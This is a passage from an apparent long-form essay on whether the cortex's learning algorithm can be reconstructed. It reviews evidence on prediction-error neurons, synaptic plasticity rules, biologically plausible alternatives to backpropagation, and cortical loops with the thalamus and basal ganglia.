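| 4 | Receives errors from the level below | Represents the feature at the current location | Receives input and sharpens it through competition | Recognises patterns in the input |
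| 5 | Sends predictions down | Represents shifts between locations and helps drive movement | Relays feedback to layer 6 | Combines evidence from above and below into a belief |
| 6 | Shares the deep layers' role of making predictions | Tracks location relative to the object | Strengthens matching input to layer 4 and suppresses its surroundings | Computes the feedback for lower areas |

Three of these theories assign different purposes to the connection from layer 6 to layer 4. In predictive coding, it can carry a prediction that layer 4 compares with its input, so a correct prediction leaves less error activity. In Grossberg's theory, it supports the expected input, so a good match strengthens and prolongs the response, and learning happens during the match. In the thousand-brains theory, it carries the sensor's location on the object to layer 4, where cells primed for a feature at that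 location fire first and silence their neighbours. The same axons fit all three theories, though Harris and Shepherd note that in rodents they often excite layer 4 only weakly.

The strong route from the superficial layers to layer 5 is just as ambiguous. Bastos and colleagues propose that it carries estimates, which the deep cells turn into predictions for lower areas, while the superficial layers send errors to higher areas. *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* proposes that layer 2/3 uses past input from layer 4 and context from higher areas to predict what layer 5 is about to receive directly from the thalamus. The thalamic input to layer 5 then tests the prediction and serves as the teaching signal.

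Douglas and Martin instead proposed that neurons in the superficial layers explore possible interpretations of the input and jointly settle on one. A single circuit can even do several of these jobs. *A model of individualized canonical microcircuits supporting cognitive operations* examines how one circuit model can either control which signals get through or hold information in working memory, and tuning is an important part of the explanation.

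A better wiring map could rule out some versions of these theories, but it couldn't easily settle what the signals mean, because an axon carrying a prediction and one carrying an error can look identical under a microscope. *Dynamics of neocortical networks* (Luhmann, 2023) also reports that during repeated activity, synapses on some interneurons weaken within a second, while those on others strengthen.

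### The search for prediction-error neurons

Physiologists can look for the signals directly. If superficial pyramidal cells carry errors, they should respond strongly to a stimulus when it is unexpected and weakly when it is expected. In the simplest experiment, an animal hears one tone many times and then a different one, and its neurons respond more to the second tone.

Adaptation can explain this without prediction. Neurons that have responded repeatedly to one tone often respond less to it, while neurons that prefer the other tone have not adapted. A test for prediction has to distinguish stimuli that are unexpected from those that merely haven't occurred recently.

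In 2011, Travis Meyer and Carl Olson showed monkeys pairs of pictures in a fixed order until the animals had learned the pairs, then sometimes changed the second picture. Neurons in a high-level visual area fired more when the second picture violated the learned pairing. The pictures were all familiar, so simple adaptation is a poor explanation. The result shows that expectation affects this area, but it doesn't show which cell class compares the prediction with the input.

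In work posted in 2024, Jacob Westerberg and his colleagues separated the two explanations another way. They accustomed mice and monkeys to a sequence of three identical visual patterns followed by a different one. The change was then predictable, but adaptation would still favour a strong response to it. Occasionally they showed the same pattern four times, so the fourth was unexpected even though the animal had just seen it three times.

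Neurons in sensory cortex responded strongly to the predictable change but showed no comparable early response to the unexpected repeat. Signals that distinguished the repeat appeared mainly in higher areas. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if errors started in sensory cortex and travelled upwards. André Bastos, who led the 2012 paper on layer assignments, was one of the study's senior researchers. Defenders of predictive coding can reply that the mouse may not care about such an abstract sequence, or that its sensory cortex predicts over a shorter period.

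Georg Keller's group has found better evidence by using predictions that come from an animal's own movement. A mouse runs through a virtual tunnel whose walls move past at a speed that matches its running. In 2012 the group reported that some superficial neurons in primary visual cortex respond strongly when the walls suddenly stop while the mouse keeps running. Adaptation to a repeated picture doesn't easily explain this, because the neurons become more active when the visual motion stops.

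Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem proposed a simpler explanation in 2021. They showed mice stripes that moved and then stopped at times unrelated to running. Neurons still responded strongly to the stops, and more strongly when the mice were running. Many of these neurons responded best to slow movement. A neuron that responds best to slow stripes and becomes more excitable during running would look like an error neuron in Keller's experiment, even if it compared nothing. In 2023 Keller and his colleagues reported that the general boost from running could not account for their original responses. So the simpler explanation probably covers some of these neurons but not all.

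In 2025, Magdalena Solyga and Keller extended the finding to hearing. They made the loudness of a sound depend on how fast a mouse ran, then briefly broke the link. Neurons in the superficial layers of auditory cortex responded to the mismatch, much as those in visual cortex do. The responses were larger when they also broke the link between running and visual motion at the same moment. This supports a similar computation in the two sensory areas, but it doesn't fit a strict hierarchy in which each sense computes its errors separately.

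It is also unclear what the neurons signal. In the equations, an error is a difference, so if the brain expects 8 units of activity and receives 10, the error is 2. In a 2024 study, Shohei Furutachi and colleagues showed mice an unexpected pattern in a familiar virtual corridor. Superficial neurons that already preferred that pattern responded to it more strongly. Their activity represented the pattern itself, not its difference from the expected one. The stronger response required both Vip cells and input from the thalamus. It could help an animal attend to something new, and perhaps learn about it, without any neuron computing the difference.

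Bastos and colleagues cite an experiment in which activating layer 6 cells in mouse visual cortex reduced visual responses by 76% in the thalamus and by 80–84% in the cortex. This shows that deep cells can strongly suppress other neurons. But reducing every response by the same proportion, which engineers call gain control, is different from subtracting a prediction. Two responses of 10 and 20 become 2 and 4 if the circuit removes 80% of each, and 2 and 12 if it subtracts 8 from each. Harris and Shepherd take such experiments as evidence for gain control.

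The evidence for Bastos's layer assignments is therefore rather weak, although expectation clearly changes cortical activity. A large group of researchers is now collecting a shared set of recordings with several kinds of violated expectation to find out whether the responses depend on the same mechanism. If they don't, "prediction error" may refer to several different processes.

### Which algorithms the wiring rules out

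The anatomy rules out a purely one-way network, because excitatory neurons connect back to others of their own class and higher areas send signals to lower ones. It also rules out columns that learn entirely alone. Harris and Shepherd cite an estimate that more than half of the synapses in a small block of cortex come from axons that originate outside it.

Some artificial networks also fail as literal descriptions of the whole circuit. In the original Hopfield network, which stores memories as stable patterns of activity, each connection has the same strength in both directions. Layer 4 excites the superficial layers strongly but gets little excitation back, so at least this part of the cortex lacks that symmetry. Models in which one unit excites some cells and inhibits others also need changing, because most cortical neurons either only excite or only inhibit other cells.

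One can easily rule out too much, though. In 1989, Douglas and colleagues concluded that because excitation and inhibition lasted so long, cortical processing couldn't depend on precise timing between inputs. Later experiments in rodent touch and hearing areas found that inhibition arrives just after excitation, leaving a brief window in which a neuron can fire. Small differences in timing help layer 4 cells in these areas tell stimuli apart.

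The wiring is compatible with at least some version of each of the four theories in the table, and with the self-supervised proposal. It is also compatible with schemes that approximate backpropagation, since feedback axons could carry a teaching signal. These theories differ on what an error is, where it occurs and whether learning needs one, so an engineer with only the wiring diagram would still be missing most of the learning algorithm.

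This isn't enough to refute the strong reconstruction claim, because physiology may be able to separate some of the candidates. For example, if a mouse learns to expect a picture, Bastos's scheme predicts that superficial pyramidal cells will become quieter when the picture appears. In the self-supervised scheme, the superficial layers should keep carrying a prediction, and the mismatch in layer 5 should shrink. In a 2024 study, Colleen Gillon and colleagues tracked cells in layers 2/3 and 5 over several days while mice watched sequences that sometimes broke a pattern. Many neurons in both layers responded differently when the pattern was broken. With experience, the cell bodies became less sensitive to these violations, while the dendrites near the surface became more sensitive. Neither scheme's division of labour between layers predicts this, so part of the answer may lie within single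 cells.

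## Is the rule by which cortical synapses learn already known?

Experimenters have several reliable ways to strengthen or weaken a cortical synapse. They know much less about how the cortex determines which of its billions of synapses should change for the animal to get better at what it is doing. Backpropagation solves this problem, called credit assignment, but it uses information that isn't obviously available to a synapse.

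### Credit assignment in a small network

Take a network with one input, two middle units called A and B, and one output. The input is 1, and its connections to A and B both have a weight of 1, so A and B both have an activity of 1. A's connection to the output has a weight of 2 and B's has a weight of −1, which gives

output = (2 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 1

Suppose the right answer is 2, so the error is 1. Backpropagation changes each early connection by a tenth of the error times the outgoing weight times the input:

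change in input-to-A weight = 0.1 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2

change in input-to-B weight = 0.1 × 1 × (−1) × 1 = −0.1

The weights become 1.2 and 0.9, and the output rises to 1.5 even if the later connections stay as they are.

Before the change, the two early connections had the same weight, carried the same input and fed equally active units. Yet one had to strengthen and the other to weaken, only because the weights at the far ends of the two units' output fibres differed.

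| Quantity | Value here | Is it available at a real synapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the connection | 1 for both | Yes, the sending cell releases its transmitter there |
| Activity of the middle unit | 1 for both | Mostly; spikes travel back from the cell body into the dendrites but fade on the way to distant branches |
| Step size | 0.1 | Yes, the cell's chemistry could set it |
| Error at the output | 1 | Only if some signal brings it back |
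| Outgoing weight | 2 for A, −1 for B | Not directly, because it belongs to a different synapse |

A neuron could use the product of the last two quantities in place of the separate values. That product is 2 for A and −1 for B, and most proposals for how the cortex learns are ways of getting something like it to the right neuron.

Two practical problems remain. A computer stores each unit's activity while it calculates the errors, but a neuron has to keep responding to new input. Errors can also be negative, but a neuron can't fire a negative number of times.

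### Rules measured in slices of brain

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them strengthens. The simplest Hebbian rule multiplies the input by the activity of the receiving unit. In the small network, this rule would add 0.1 to both early weights, and it would do the same if the right answer were 0. Hebbian learning can pick out patterns in the input, but the right answer affects it only if something else uses that answer to control which neurons fire.

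Experimenters later found that the order of firing matters. In 1997 Henry Markram and his colleagues recorded from pairs of connected pyramidal neurons in slices of young rat cortex. The synapse strengthened when the sending neuron repeatedly fired 10 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakened when it fired 10 milliseconds after. A gap of 100 milliseconds had no effect. In 1998 Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo found that in cultured hippocampal neurons, most of the change happened when the two neurons fired within about 20 milliseconds of each other, in either order. This effect is called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP, and for years it was the standard answer to how cortical synapses learn.

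STDP depends heavily on the conditions. In 2001 Per Jesper Sjöström and his colleagues found that slow pairings in rat visual cortex didn't strengthen synapses, even in the right order, unless other inputs helped excite the cell. Pairings at 50 a second strengthened them in either order. Madar, Milstein and colleagues (2025) report in *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity* that single-spike pairings have no effect when the fluid around a slice contains a realistic amount of calcium, though pairings work if the receiving cell fires a burst of spikes. It's therefore hard to say how often a living cortex uses the textbook rule.

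Even a dependable version would be too brief for much of what animals learn. If a reward arrives one second after a good movement, the delay is 50 times as long as the 20-millisecond window. Three-factor rules get around this. Activity at a synapse leaves a temporary chemical mark, an eligibility trace, and the synapse changes only if a neuromodulator such as dopamine or noradrenaline arrives before the trace fades:

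change in weight = neuromodulator signal × eligibility trace

In 2015, Kaiwen He and colleagues paired activity at synapses in cortical slices. Noradrenaline within the next few seconds made a synapse stronger, and serotonin made it weaker. The pairing did little without either chemical.

Three-factor rules take results into account, but a neuromodulator reaches many neurons at once. In the small network, A and B would have the same trace and receive the same signal, so both weights would still change together. A network can get round this by trial and error. If A happens to be slightly more active than usual and the result improves, the signal strengthens the synapses that were exciting A. This works well for two units, but if 1,000 neurons vary together, the effect of each is mixed up with those of the other 999. Mark Harnett, who runs a laboratory at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's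 *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* that learning through neuromodulators "works, but it's inefficient".

### Plateau potentials

Recordings in the hippocampus revealed a different kind of plasticity. Some neurons there, called place cells, fire only when an animal is in a particular spot. Jeffrey Magee's laboratory recorded from single neurons in hippocampal area CA1 while mice ran on a treadmill. Sometimes a silent neuron produced a plateau potential, a large calcium-driven change in voltage across many of its dendrites, along with a burst of spikes. From the next lap onwards, that neuron fired near the spot where the plateau had happened.

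The researchers also produced place cells artificially by passing current into a silent neuron at the same spot for a few laps. The inputs that strengthened had been active up to several seconds before or after the plateau. A three-second window would cover 30 cm of track for a mouse running at 10 cm a second and 90 cm for one running at 30 cm a second. As this predicts, new place fields were wider when the mouse was running faster.

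Madar and colleagues explain this behavioural-timescale synaptic plasticity, or BTSP, with two traces. Each active synapse leaves a local trace that fades over seconds, and the plateau leaves a trace across much of the cell that fades sooner. A synapse changes when the two traces overlap. Because the synapse's trace lasts longer, an input can change the synapse from further before the plateau than after it. In models fitted to the data, the largest change from one event is 8 to 16 times what STDP can produce, which is enough for learning in a single trial. Strong synapses can also weaken, so a plateau in a new place can erase the neuron's old place field.

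The evidence that plateau potentials change synapses in the cortex is recent. *Plateau potentials are instructive signals for behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* reports that plateaus are common in layer 5 neurons of mouse visual cortex, and that a single one can cause a lasting change in what a neuron responds to. In slices, a few pairings of input and plateau strengthened or weakened particular synapses, even when the two were seconds apart. *Rapid neocortical network modifications via dendritic plateau potential induced plasticity* describes similar sudden changes in a higher visual area while mice learned about a new rewarded stimulus. Trains of rapid spikes without a plateau did not cause these changes. Inhibiting the outer dendrites, where plateaus start, slowed the change across the population.

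The case is good for layer 5 of visual cortex but much weaker elsewhere. Slices of prefrontal cortex also show a slow form of plasticity, but Madar and colleagues report that its timing is very different from that of the hippocampal form, and nobody knows whether the difference comes from the tissue or the experiment. Plateaus also don't always cause learning. In CA3, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus, *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons* found that activity at the relevant spot stayed much the same after 60 of 63 plateaus.

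BTSP also leaves the credit assignment problem unsolved. Because a plateau causes a neuron's active synapses to change, the problem becomes how the cortex produces plateaus in the right neurons at the right times. Inhibition, novelty and strong input to the outer dendrites all affect plateaus, but researchers can't yet predict when one will occur, even in CA1.

### Five proposals for replacing backpropagation

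Theorists have instead started with what backpropagation achieves and looked for parts of the cortex that could do something similar.

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and his colleagues showed that the feedback doesn't need the correct weights. Suppose a fixed feedback connection multiplies the error sent to B by +1, although B's outgoing weight is −1. At first B's early connection changes in the wrong direction. But the feedback makes B more active on examples where the output was too low, and B's activity on those examples causes the ordinary rule to raise its outgoing weight. Over many examples that weight becomes positive, so the feedback then has the correct sign. Networks with random feedback learned simple tasks nearly as well as networks trained with backpropagation. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and his colleagues found that random feedback did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet's photographs.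 Mohamed Akrout and his colleagues closed most of that gap in 2019 by letting the feedback connections learn as well.

James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz used a predictive coding network in 2017, and the same numbers show how it works. The output is held at the right answer, 2, while A and B settle at the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors, about 1.33 for A and 0.83 for B. The input had predicted 1 for both, so their errors are +0.33 and −0.17. Each early synapse changes by its input times the error of the unit it feeds. The changes are in the ratio of 2 to −1, exactly as in backpropagation, and every number needed is available nearby, though in larger networks the match is usually only approximate. The output's influence on A still has to be as strong as A's influence on the output, but both connections join the same two cells, so a local rule could make their strengths converge.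 The harder requirement is neurons that signal errors, for which the evidence is mixed.

In 2018, João Sacramento and his colleagues proposed a model in which each neuron carries its own error signal. Feedback from higher areas arrives at the neuron's apical dendrite, the long branch that rises towards the brain's surface. Nearby inhibitory cells learn to predict and cancel that feedback, so the dendrite stays quiet unless something unexpected happens. When the right answer changes activity in the higher areas, the cancellation fails, and the leftover voltage, positive or negative, is the neuron's error. This voltage raises or lowers the neuron's firing, and the synapses near the cell body then change until they produce the new firing on their own. The network can learn while it keeps responding to input.

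Alexandre Payeur and his colleagues proposed in 2021 that neurons send the two kinds of information in different patterns of spikes. A neuron's firing rate, counting each burst as one event, depends on its input. The fraction of those events that are bursts depends on feedback to its apical dendrite. Suppose a neuron produces 10 events a second, and 20% of them are usually bursts. If feedback raises this to 30%, the neuron produces three bursts a second instead of the usual two, and its active synapses strengthen. If the fraction falls to 10%, they weaken. Some synapses respond mainly to isolated spikes and others mainly to bursts, so downstream cells could receive the two signals separately.

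Yuhang Song and his colleagues argued in 2024 that the cortex may do something better than backpropagation. Their networks, like Whittington and Bogacz's, settle into the activity they should have had before changing their weights. In their example, a bear that sees a river expects to hear water and smell salmon, but its ears are damaged, so it smells the salmon and hears nothing. Suppose one middle unit represents the river, and all weights and activities start at 1. One step of backpropagation lowers the expectation of sound by 19%, but it also weakens the shared connection into the middle unit, so the expectation of salmon wrongly falls by 10%. If the unit settles first, the weight from river to salmon rises to compensate. The expectation of sound then falls by about 8% and that of salmon by only about 1%, which is less than a third of the unwanted change for each unit of correction.

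Given the same network and experience, these two rules lead the bear to expect different things, so a defender of the strong reconstruction claim can't treat them as equivalent.

### Two rules in one neuron

In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) followed individual synapses on layer 2 and 3 pyramidal neurons in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. On the basal dendrites, which grow near the cell body, the synapses that strengthened tended to be those active when the neuron fired, while on the apical dendrites they tended to be those active together with neighbouring synapses. When the researchers stopped the neurons from firing, basal synapses strengthened less, but apical synapses strengthened as before.

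The basal result is the best evidence in this group that something like Hebb's rule operates in a living, learning cortex. The apical result rules out a single rule for all the synapses on these neurons. In UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, Komiyama said that this "fundamentally changes" how researchers understand credit assignment. That seems too strong, because neither rule includes whether the movement succeeded. Feedback could still affect learning by changing when the neuron fires, as in Sacramento's model, but basal synapses would also depend on firing under plain Hebbian learning.

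The compartments don't always change together, either. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, taught mice to fear a sound and recorded from the same layers in auditory cortex. Responses to the sound grew in the outermost apical branches but not in the basal ones. The recordings measured the dendrites' activity, not the strength of single synapses, so the result doesn't contradict Wright's finding. But it makes applying a rule from one area and task to the whole cortex risky.

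### Teaching signals for individual neurons

To look for a neuron's error signal, a researcher needs to know what the neuron should have done, which nobody knows in ordinary learning. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by deciding for themselves what each neuron should do. They chose eight or ten layer 5 neurons in a mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, and had a computer rotate a striped pattern according to those neurons' activity. Activity in half of the neurons, chosen at random, turned the pattern towards a target angle, and activity in the other half turned it away. The mouse got sugar water if it reached the target within 28 seconds.

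Six mice improved over two weeks, mostly because the neurons that turned the pattern away became less active. Throughout, the researchers also recorded from the neurons' apical dendrites. A neuron's dendrite and cell body are nearly always active together, so the researchers estimated the dendritic signal that usually accompanies a cell-body signal of a given size, then checked whether each dendritic signal was larger or smaller than expected.

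The two groups of neurons responded in opposite ways. When the pattern was moving towards the target, dendritic signals were relatively large in the helpful neurons and relatively small in the unhelpful ones. When it was moving away, this reversed. All six mice showed the effect. If the cortex broadcast a single error signal, both groups should have responded in the same way.

This result favours the proposals in which feedback reaches the apical dendrites, especially Sacramento's and Payeur's. It also counts against the simplest form of random feedback, which works because a neuron's outgoing weights gradually align with the feedback. Here the computer fixed each neuron's effect on the pattern, so that alignment could not happen. If these are teaching signals, either the feedback connections must have learned or the cortex must have worked out the signals some other way.

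But the opposite signals in the two groups could also arise without anything computing an error. The pattern moves towards the target exactly when the helpful neurons are more active than the others, and whatever excites them at that moment might also reach their dendrites. The effect remained in neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both periods, which makes this explanation less likely. But bystander neurons whose activity rose and fell with one of the groups had the same dendritic signals as that group, as either explanation would predict.

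The team then used light to activate inhibitory cells in layer 1, which suppress apical dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared and learning suffered. The team had recalibrated the task with the light on, so it wasn't harder just because the neurons were quieter. But the light also removed information about reward and disrupted anything else those dendrites were doing. The experiment shows that the mice needed working apical dendrites to learn normally, but not whether they needed the neuron-specific part of the signal.

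The signal also doesn't quite match what backpropagation would send, because it depended on whether the error was growing or shrinking, not on how large it was. Francioni and colleagues think it might fit target propagation, another alternative to backpropagation, in which a neuron receives, instead of an error, the activity it should have had. They also say the signals might serve some moment-to-moment computation rather than change synapses.

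Other recordings from apical dendrites suggest a less specific signal. In *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites*, Benezra, Patel and colleagues trained mice to distinguish two directions of whisker movement, only one of which led to a reward. Training made the outer dendrites of layer 5 neurons more selective for both directions equally. *Modeling unsigned temporal difference errors in apical dendrites of L5 neurons* (2025) proposes a model in which these dendrites receive an unsigned error, based on recordings from the same part of the cortex in mice learning to discriminate textures. An unsigned error gives the size of a surprise but not whether things went better or worse than expected. It could determine when a neuron learns, but something else would have to determine which way the neuron changes. The cortex may use both kinds of signal, or different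 areas may use different ones.

### What is missing

Published papers propose several rules that nobody can yet tell apart. Experiments have narrowed the field somewhat. A single broadcast signal probably doesn't fully explain learning, at least in retrosplenial cortex, and fixed random feedback looks unlikely there. Theories in which every synapse on a neuron follows the same rule need changing. But the proposals are flexible enough to fit new evidence. For example, a theorist can move the errors in a predictive coding network from separate neurons into dendrites and keep nearly the same equations, so evidence for errors in dendrites doesn't rule out Whittington and Bogacz's approach. Payeur's rule depends on the number of bursts, which the calcium recordings in Francioni's experiment don't measure directly.

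The published literature doesn't include the measurement that would settle this. Wright's team watched synapses change and Francioni's team knew what each neuron should have done, but neither team did both. Someone would have to do both in the same neurons, then swap the roles of the two groups halfway through training, so that neurons that used to turn the pattern towards the target now turned it away. If the dendritic signals are neuron-specific errors, they should reverse as the mouse adjusts, and the synapses should start changing in the other direction. If the signals only reflect which neurons tend to be active together, they should stay with the old groups for as long as those neurons keep being active together.

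Even that would cover only one class of neuron. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* notes that researchers mostly know plasticity rules for whole pathways and for excitatory or projecting neurons. Sacramento's model depends on inhibitory cells learning to cancel feedback accurately, so it needs rules for the synapses that have been studied less.

This counts against the strong form of the reconstruction claim. The weak form holds up better than one might expect, since theorists suggested looking for neuron-specific errors in apical dendrites. But they needed a new experiment to find out whether such errors were there.

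### Would backpropagation do instead?

An engineer might not care which candidate is right, especially if Marblestone is correct that modern AI has largely mastered learning rules. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, went further in 2023 and suggested it may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. If so, someone who had worked out the cortex's architecture and training signals could use backpropagation as the learning rule and build a machine that learns as well as an animal or better. This is a good argument for the middle claim.

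It would be a reconstruction only if the substitute made little difference, and there are reasons to doubt that. A plateau can change a neuron's responses in one trial. An artificial network can also learn one example in a single large step, but this tends to damage what it learned before, as in the example of the bear and the salmon. Marblestone himself notes in Asterisk that the stored knowledge of today's AI systems is fixed after training. Animals keep learning all their lives. The brain's rule may partly explain this difference, though the hippocampus and the architecture of the cortex could be just as important.

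Engineers could test how much the rule matters by building two networks with the same architecture and training signals, one using backpropagation and the other a rule such as Song's, and giving both the experience of a young animal. If both learned at the animal's pace and made the same mistakes as the animal, the choice between rules could wait. If only one did, that would be better evidence about the cortex's rule than any slice experiment has provided.

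## Can the cortex be understood apart from the thalamus, basal ganglia and hippocampus?

A learning rule for cortical synapses would complete the algorithm only if the cortex learns by itself, and the cortex isn't very separate anatomically. Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru (2023) point out in *How deep is the brain?* that every cortical area, whether it handles raw sensation or planning, exchanges signals with structures beneath the cortex. The three loops that matter most here connect the cortex with the thalamus, the basal ganglia (a group of deep structures that includes the striatum) and the hippocampus.

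If a loop between the cortex and one of these structures only supplies input, engineers can replace it with another source of input, as a camera can replace the eyes. If the loop supplies a training signal, they need to know what the signal measures, though perhaps not how the brain computes it. But if the loop carries out steps of the learning procedure, a model of the cortex alone would be incomplete even if it were right about every cortical cell.

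### Through the thalamus and back

Part of the thalamus is the relay that textbooks often describe. Signals from the eyes pass through the visual thalamus to primary visual cortex, which sends axons back from layer 6. But much of the thalamus gets its main input from the cortex. The largest such part in the visual system is the pulvinar. Layer 5 cells in one visual area excite cells in the pulvinar, which excite cells in another visual area, so the two areas communicate through the thalamus as well as directly.

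In 2010 Brian Theyel and his colleagues tested a route like this in slices of mouse brain. They cut the direct connection between two areas that handle touch, and activity in the first area still reached the second through the thalamus.

*Maintenance of persistent activity in a frontal thalamocortical loop* (Guo, Inagaki and colleagues, 2017) showed that a frontal area of the mouse cortex depends on the thalamus to stay active. Mice felt a pole with their whiskers, waited just over a second, then licked left or right depending on where the pole had been. During the wait, neurons in the frontal area kept firing, and their activity predicted which way the mouse would lick. When the researchers used light to silence the connected part of the thalamus, activity in the frontal area fell to 6% of normal within a tenth of a second. Karel Svoboda, the senior researcher, told HHMI, the medical institute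 that ran his laboratory, that without the thalamus the cortex "effectively becomes comatose". Silencing the frontal area instead cut activity in the thalamus to 25% of normal.

The cortex could fall silent without the thalamus even if the thalamus only supplied the excitation it needs to fire and didn't influence its pattern of activity. Guo's team therefore repeated the experiment with light 20 times weaker. This changed the average firing of 83 of the 160 cortical neurons they recorded, and 32 of those fired more, which would be surprising if the thalamus only supplied excitation. Many neurons also distinguished left from right less well, including some whose average firing hadn't changed.

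Input from other cortical areas can't easily replace input from the thalamus. In *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making*, Yang, Tipparaju and colleagues (2022) silenced different inputs to the same frontal area in mice. When they briefly silenced touch cortex while a mouse was feeling a pole, the frontal area's signal about the pole's position weakened and then recovered. When they silenced the thalamus instead, the signal collapsed and didn't recover.

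Schmitt, Wimmer and colleagues (2017), in *Thalamic amplification of cortical connectivity sustains attentional control*, found that the thalamus plays a different role for prefrontal cortex. They trained mice to follow either a light or a sound, with one of two noises beforehand signalling which rule applied. Some prefrontal neurons fired only under one rule. Neurons in the part of the thalamus connected to prefrontal cortex were also active, but nearly all fired the same way under both rules. Silencing these thalamic neurons left the prefrontal rule signal mostly intact for the first 100 milliseconds, after which it faded. Making the thalamus more excitable improved the mice's performance, while making prefrontal cortex more excitable worsened it. Schmitt's team concluded that the thalamus strengthens the influence of prefrontal neurons on one another without signalling which rule applies.

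In Guo's experiment, by contrast, 69% of the thalamic neurons distinguished left trials from right ones. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, since *Neural dynamics outside task-coding dimensions drive decision trajectories through transient amplification* presents a model in which thalamic neurons that barely distinguish the choices still drive cortical neurons that do. For now, though, it would be risky to generalize from what the thalamus does for one cortical area to what it does for the rest.

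These experiments show that the thalamus is part of the architecture, at least for frontal areas that must hold information for about a second. They provide much less evidence about learning, because the researchers silenced activity only after the mice had learned the task.

### A theory in which the thalamus teaches the cortex

Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain, thinks the thalamus is essential to learning. *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (O'Reilly, Russin and colleagues, 2020) describes the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, as something like a screen that shows the cortex's prediction and then what actually happened.

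Two sets of axons from the cortex converge on each pulvinar cell. Many weak ones come from layer 6 of higher areas and supply the prediction. A few strong ones, probably between one and six per cell, come from layer 5 of lower areas and supply the outcome. The layer 5 cells fire in bursts about 100 milliseconds apart. They are quiet for roughly the first 75 milliseconds of each cycle, while the pulvinar represents the prediction. Then they burst, and the pulvinar represents the outcome for about 25 milliseconds. The layer 6 cells use slightly old information, so they can't produce the prediction by copying the current input.

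No neuron has to calculate the error. Both patterns spread from the pulvinar through the cortex, so a cortical neuron's activity changes if the prediction was wrong, and its synapses learn from the change:

change in weight ∝ (sender × receiver during outcome) − (sender × receiver during prediction)

Suppose the sending neuron's activity stays at 0.5, and the receiving neuron's rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when the outcome arrives. The change in the synapse's strength is proportional to (0.5 × 0.7) − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.15, so the synapse strengthens, and next time the receiving neuron's activity will be closer to 0.7 before the outcome arrives. If the prediction was right, the synapse doesn't change. Because the connections between areas run both ways, each neuron's shift in activity approximates the correction that backpropagation would give it.

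O'Reilly and colleagues tested the theory with a model of the visual system. They trained it on short films of 156 objects from 20 categories, such as staplers and traffic cones, which moved and rotated while the model's simulated eyes jumped around. The model learned only by predicting the next frame, without category labels, yet its higher layers came to group the objects by shape, much as people did when they judged the same images. Two networks trained to predict with ordinary backpropagation didn't develop such categories.

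That is a good result for a theory tied this closely to anatomy, but it doesn't show that the pulvinar made the difference, because the comparison networks also had different architectures and the team had searched extensively for connections that worked. The biology is also disputed. The theory needs layer 6 axons to produce a whole pattern of activity in the pulvinar, but most researchers think these axons only adjust the activity of pulvinar cells. O'Reilly and colleagues reply that pulvinar cells fire continuously in awake animals, which is hard to explain if only the bursts from layer 5 drive them.

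The theory also counts against the idea that all cortical areas learn the same way. The parts of the thalamus that receive signals from the eyes and ears don't get these bursts, so O'Reilly and colleagues think primary sensory areas may learn mainly by Hebbian rules, with some indirect help from the pulvinar. Primary visual cortex is the best-studied area, but working out how it learns might not reveal the main learning mechanism of the higher areas.

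Experimenters could test the central claim by silencing the pulvinar while an animal watches a new sequence of pictures, then letting the pulvinar recover and checking whether the cortex has learned to predict the sequence. Normal learning would be strong evidence against the theory. A failure to learn would be harder to interpret, because silencing the pulvinar might also stop the animal from seeing or attending to the pictures properly.

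Byrnes doesn't rely on O'Reilly's mechanism, but he also thinks one of the thalamus's main functions is to be part of the cortex's learning algorithm. George's microcircuit theory gives the thalamus a role too. So people who want to reconstruct "the cortex" often already include the thalamus.

### The basal ganglia and reward

The loop through the basal ganglia starts with axons that run from nearly the whole cortex to the striatum. The output cells of the basal ganglia fire almost constantly and inhibit parts of the thalamus and brainstem. When certain striatal cells fire, they inhibit those output cells, which releases the thalamus to excite the cortex. Other striatal cells have the opposite effect. The usual interpretation is that the cortex generates possible actions and the basal ganglia help select one.

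Dopamine trains the selection. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine neurons report an error in predicting reward:

error = reward now + value of what comes next − value expected until now

(The full version slightly discounts the value of future rewards.) Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1. At first the monkey doesn't expect juice after the light, so the juice produces an error of 1. Once it has learned that the light predicts juice, the light produces an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the juice produces 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −1. Schultz had recorded this pattern in monkeys' dopamine neurons, which fired a burst at the juice early in training and at the light later on, and paused when expected juice failed to arrive.

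In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and her colleagues showed that the dopamine signal can cause learning. Once rats have learned that a sound predicts sugar, they normally learn little about a light added to the sound, because they already expect the sugar. When the researchers activated the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats learned about the light too.

This loop supplies a training signal. Whether engineers can treat the rest of the loop as a separate module depends on where the brain stores learned skills. Researchers have tested this by damaging the basal ganglia before or after an animal learns a skill.

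Young zebra finches learn their song by copying an adult. Around 1990, researchers found that damage to the part of the basal ganglia involved in song prevented young birds from developing a normal, stable song, while adults with the same damage mostly kept singing the song they had already learned. In these birds, the basal ganglia seem to guide learning in other circuits.

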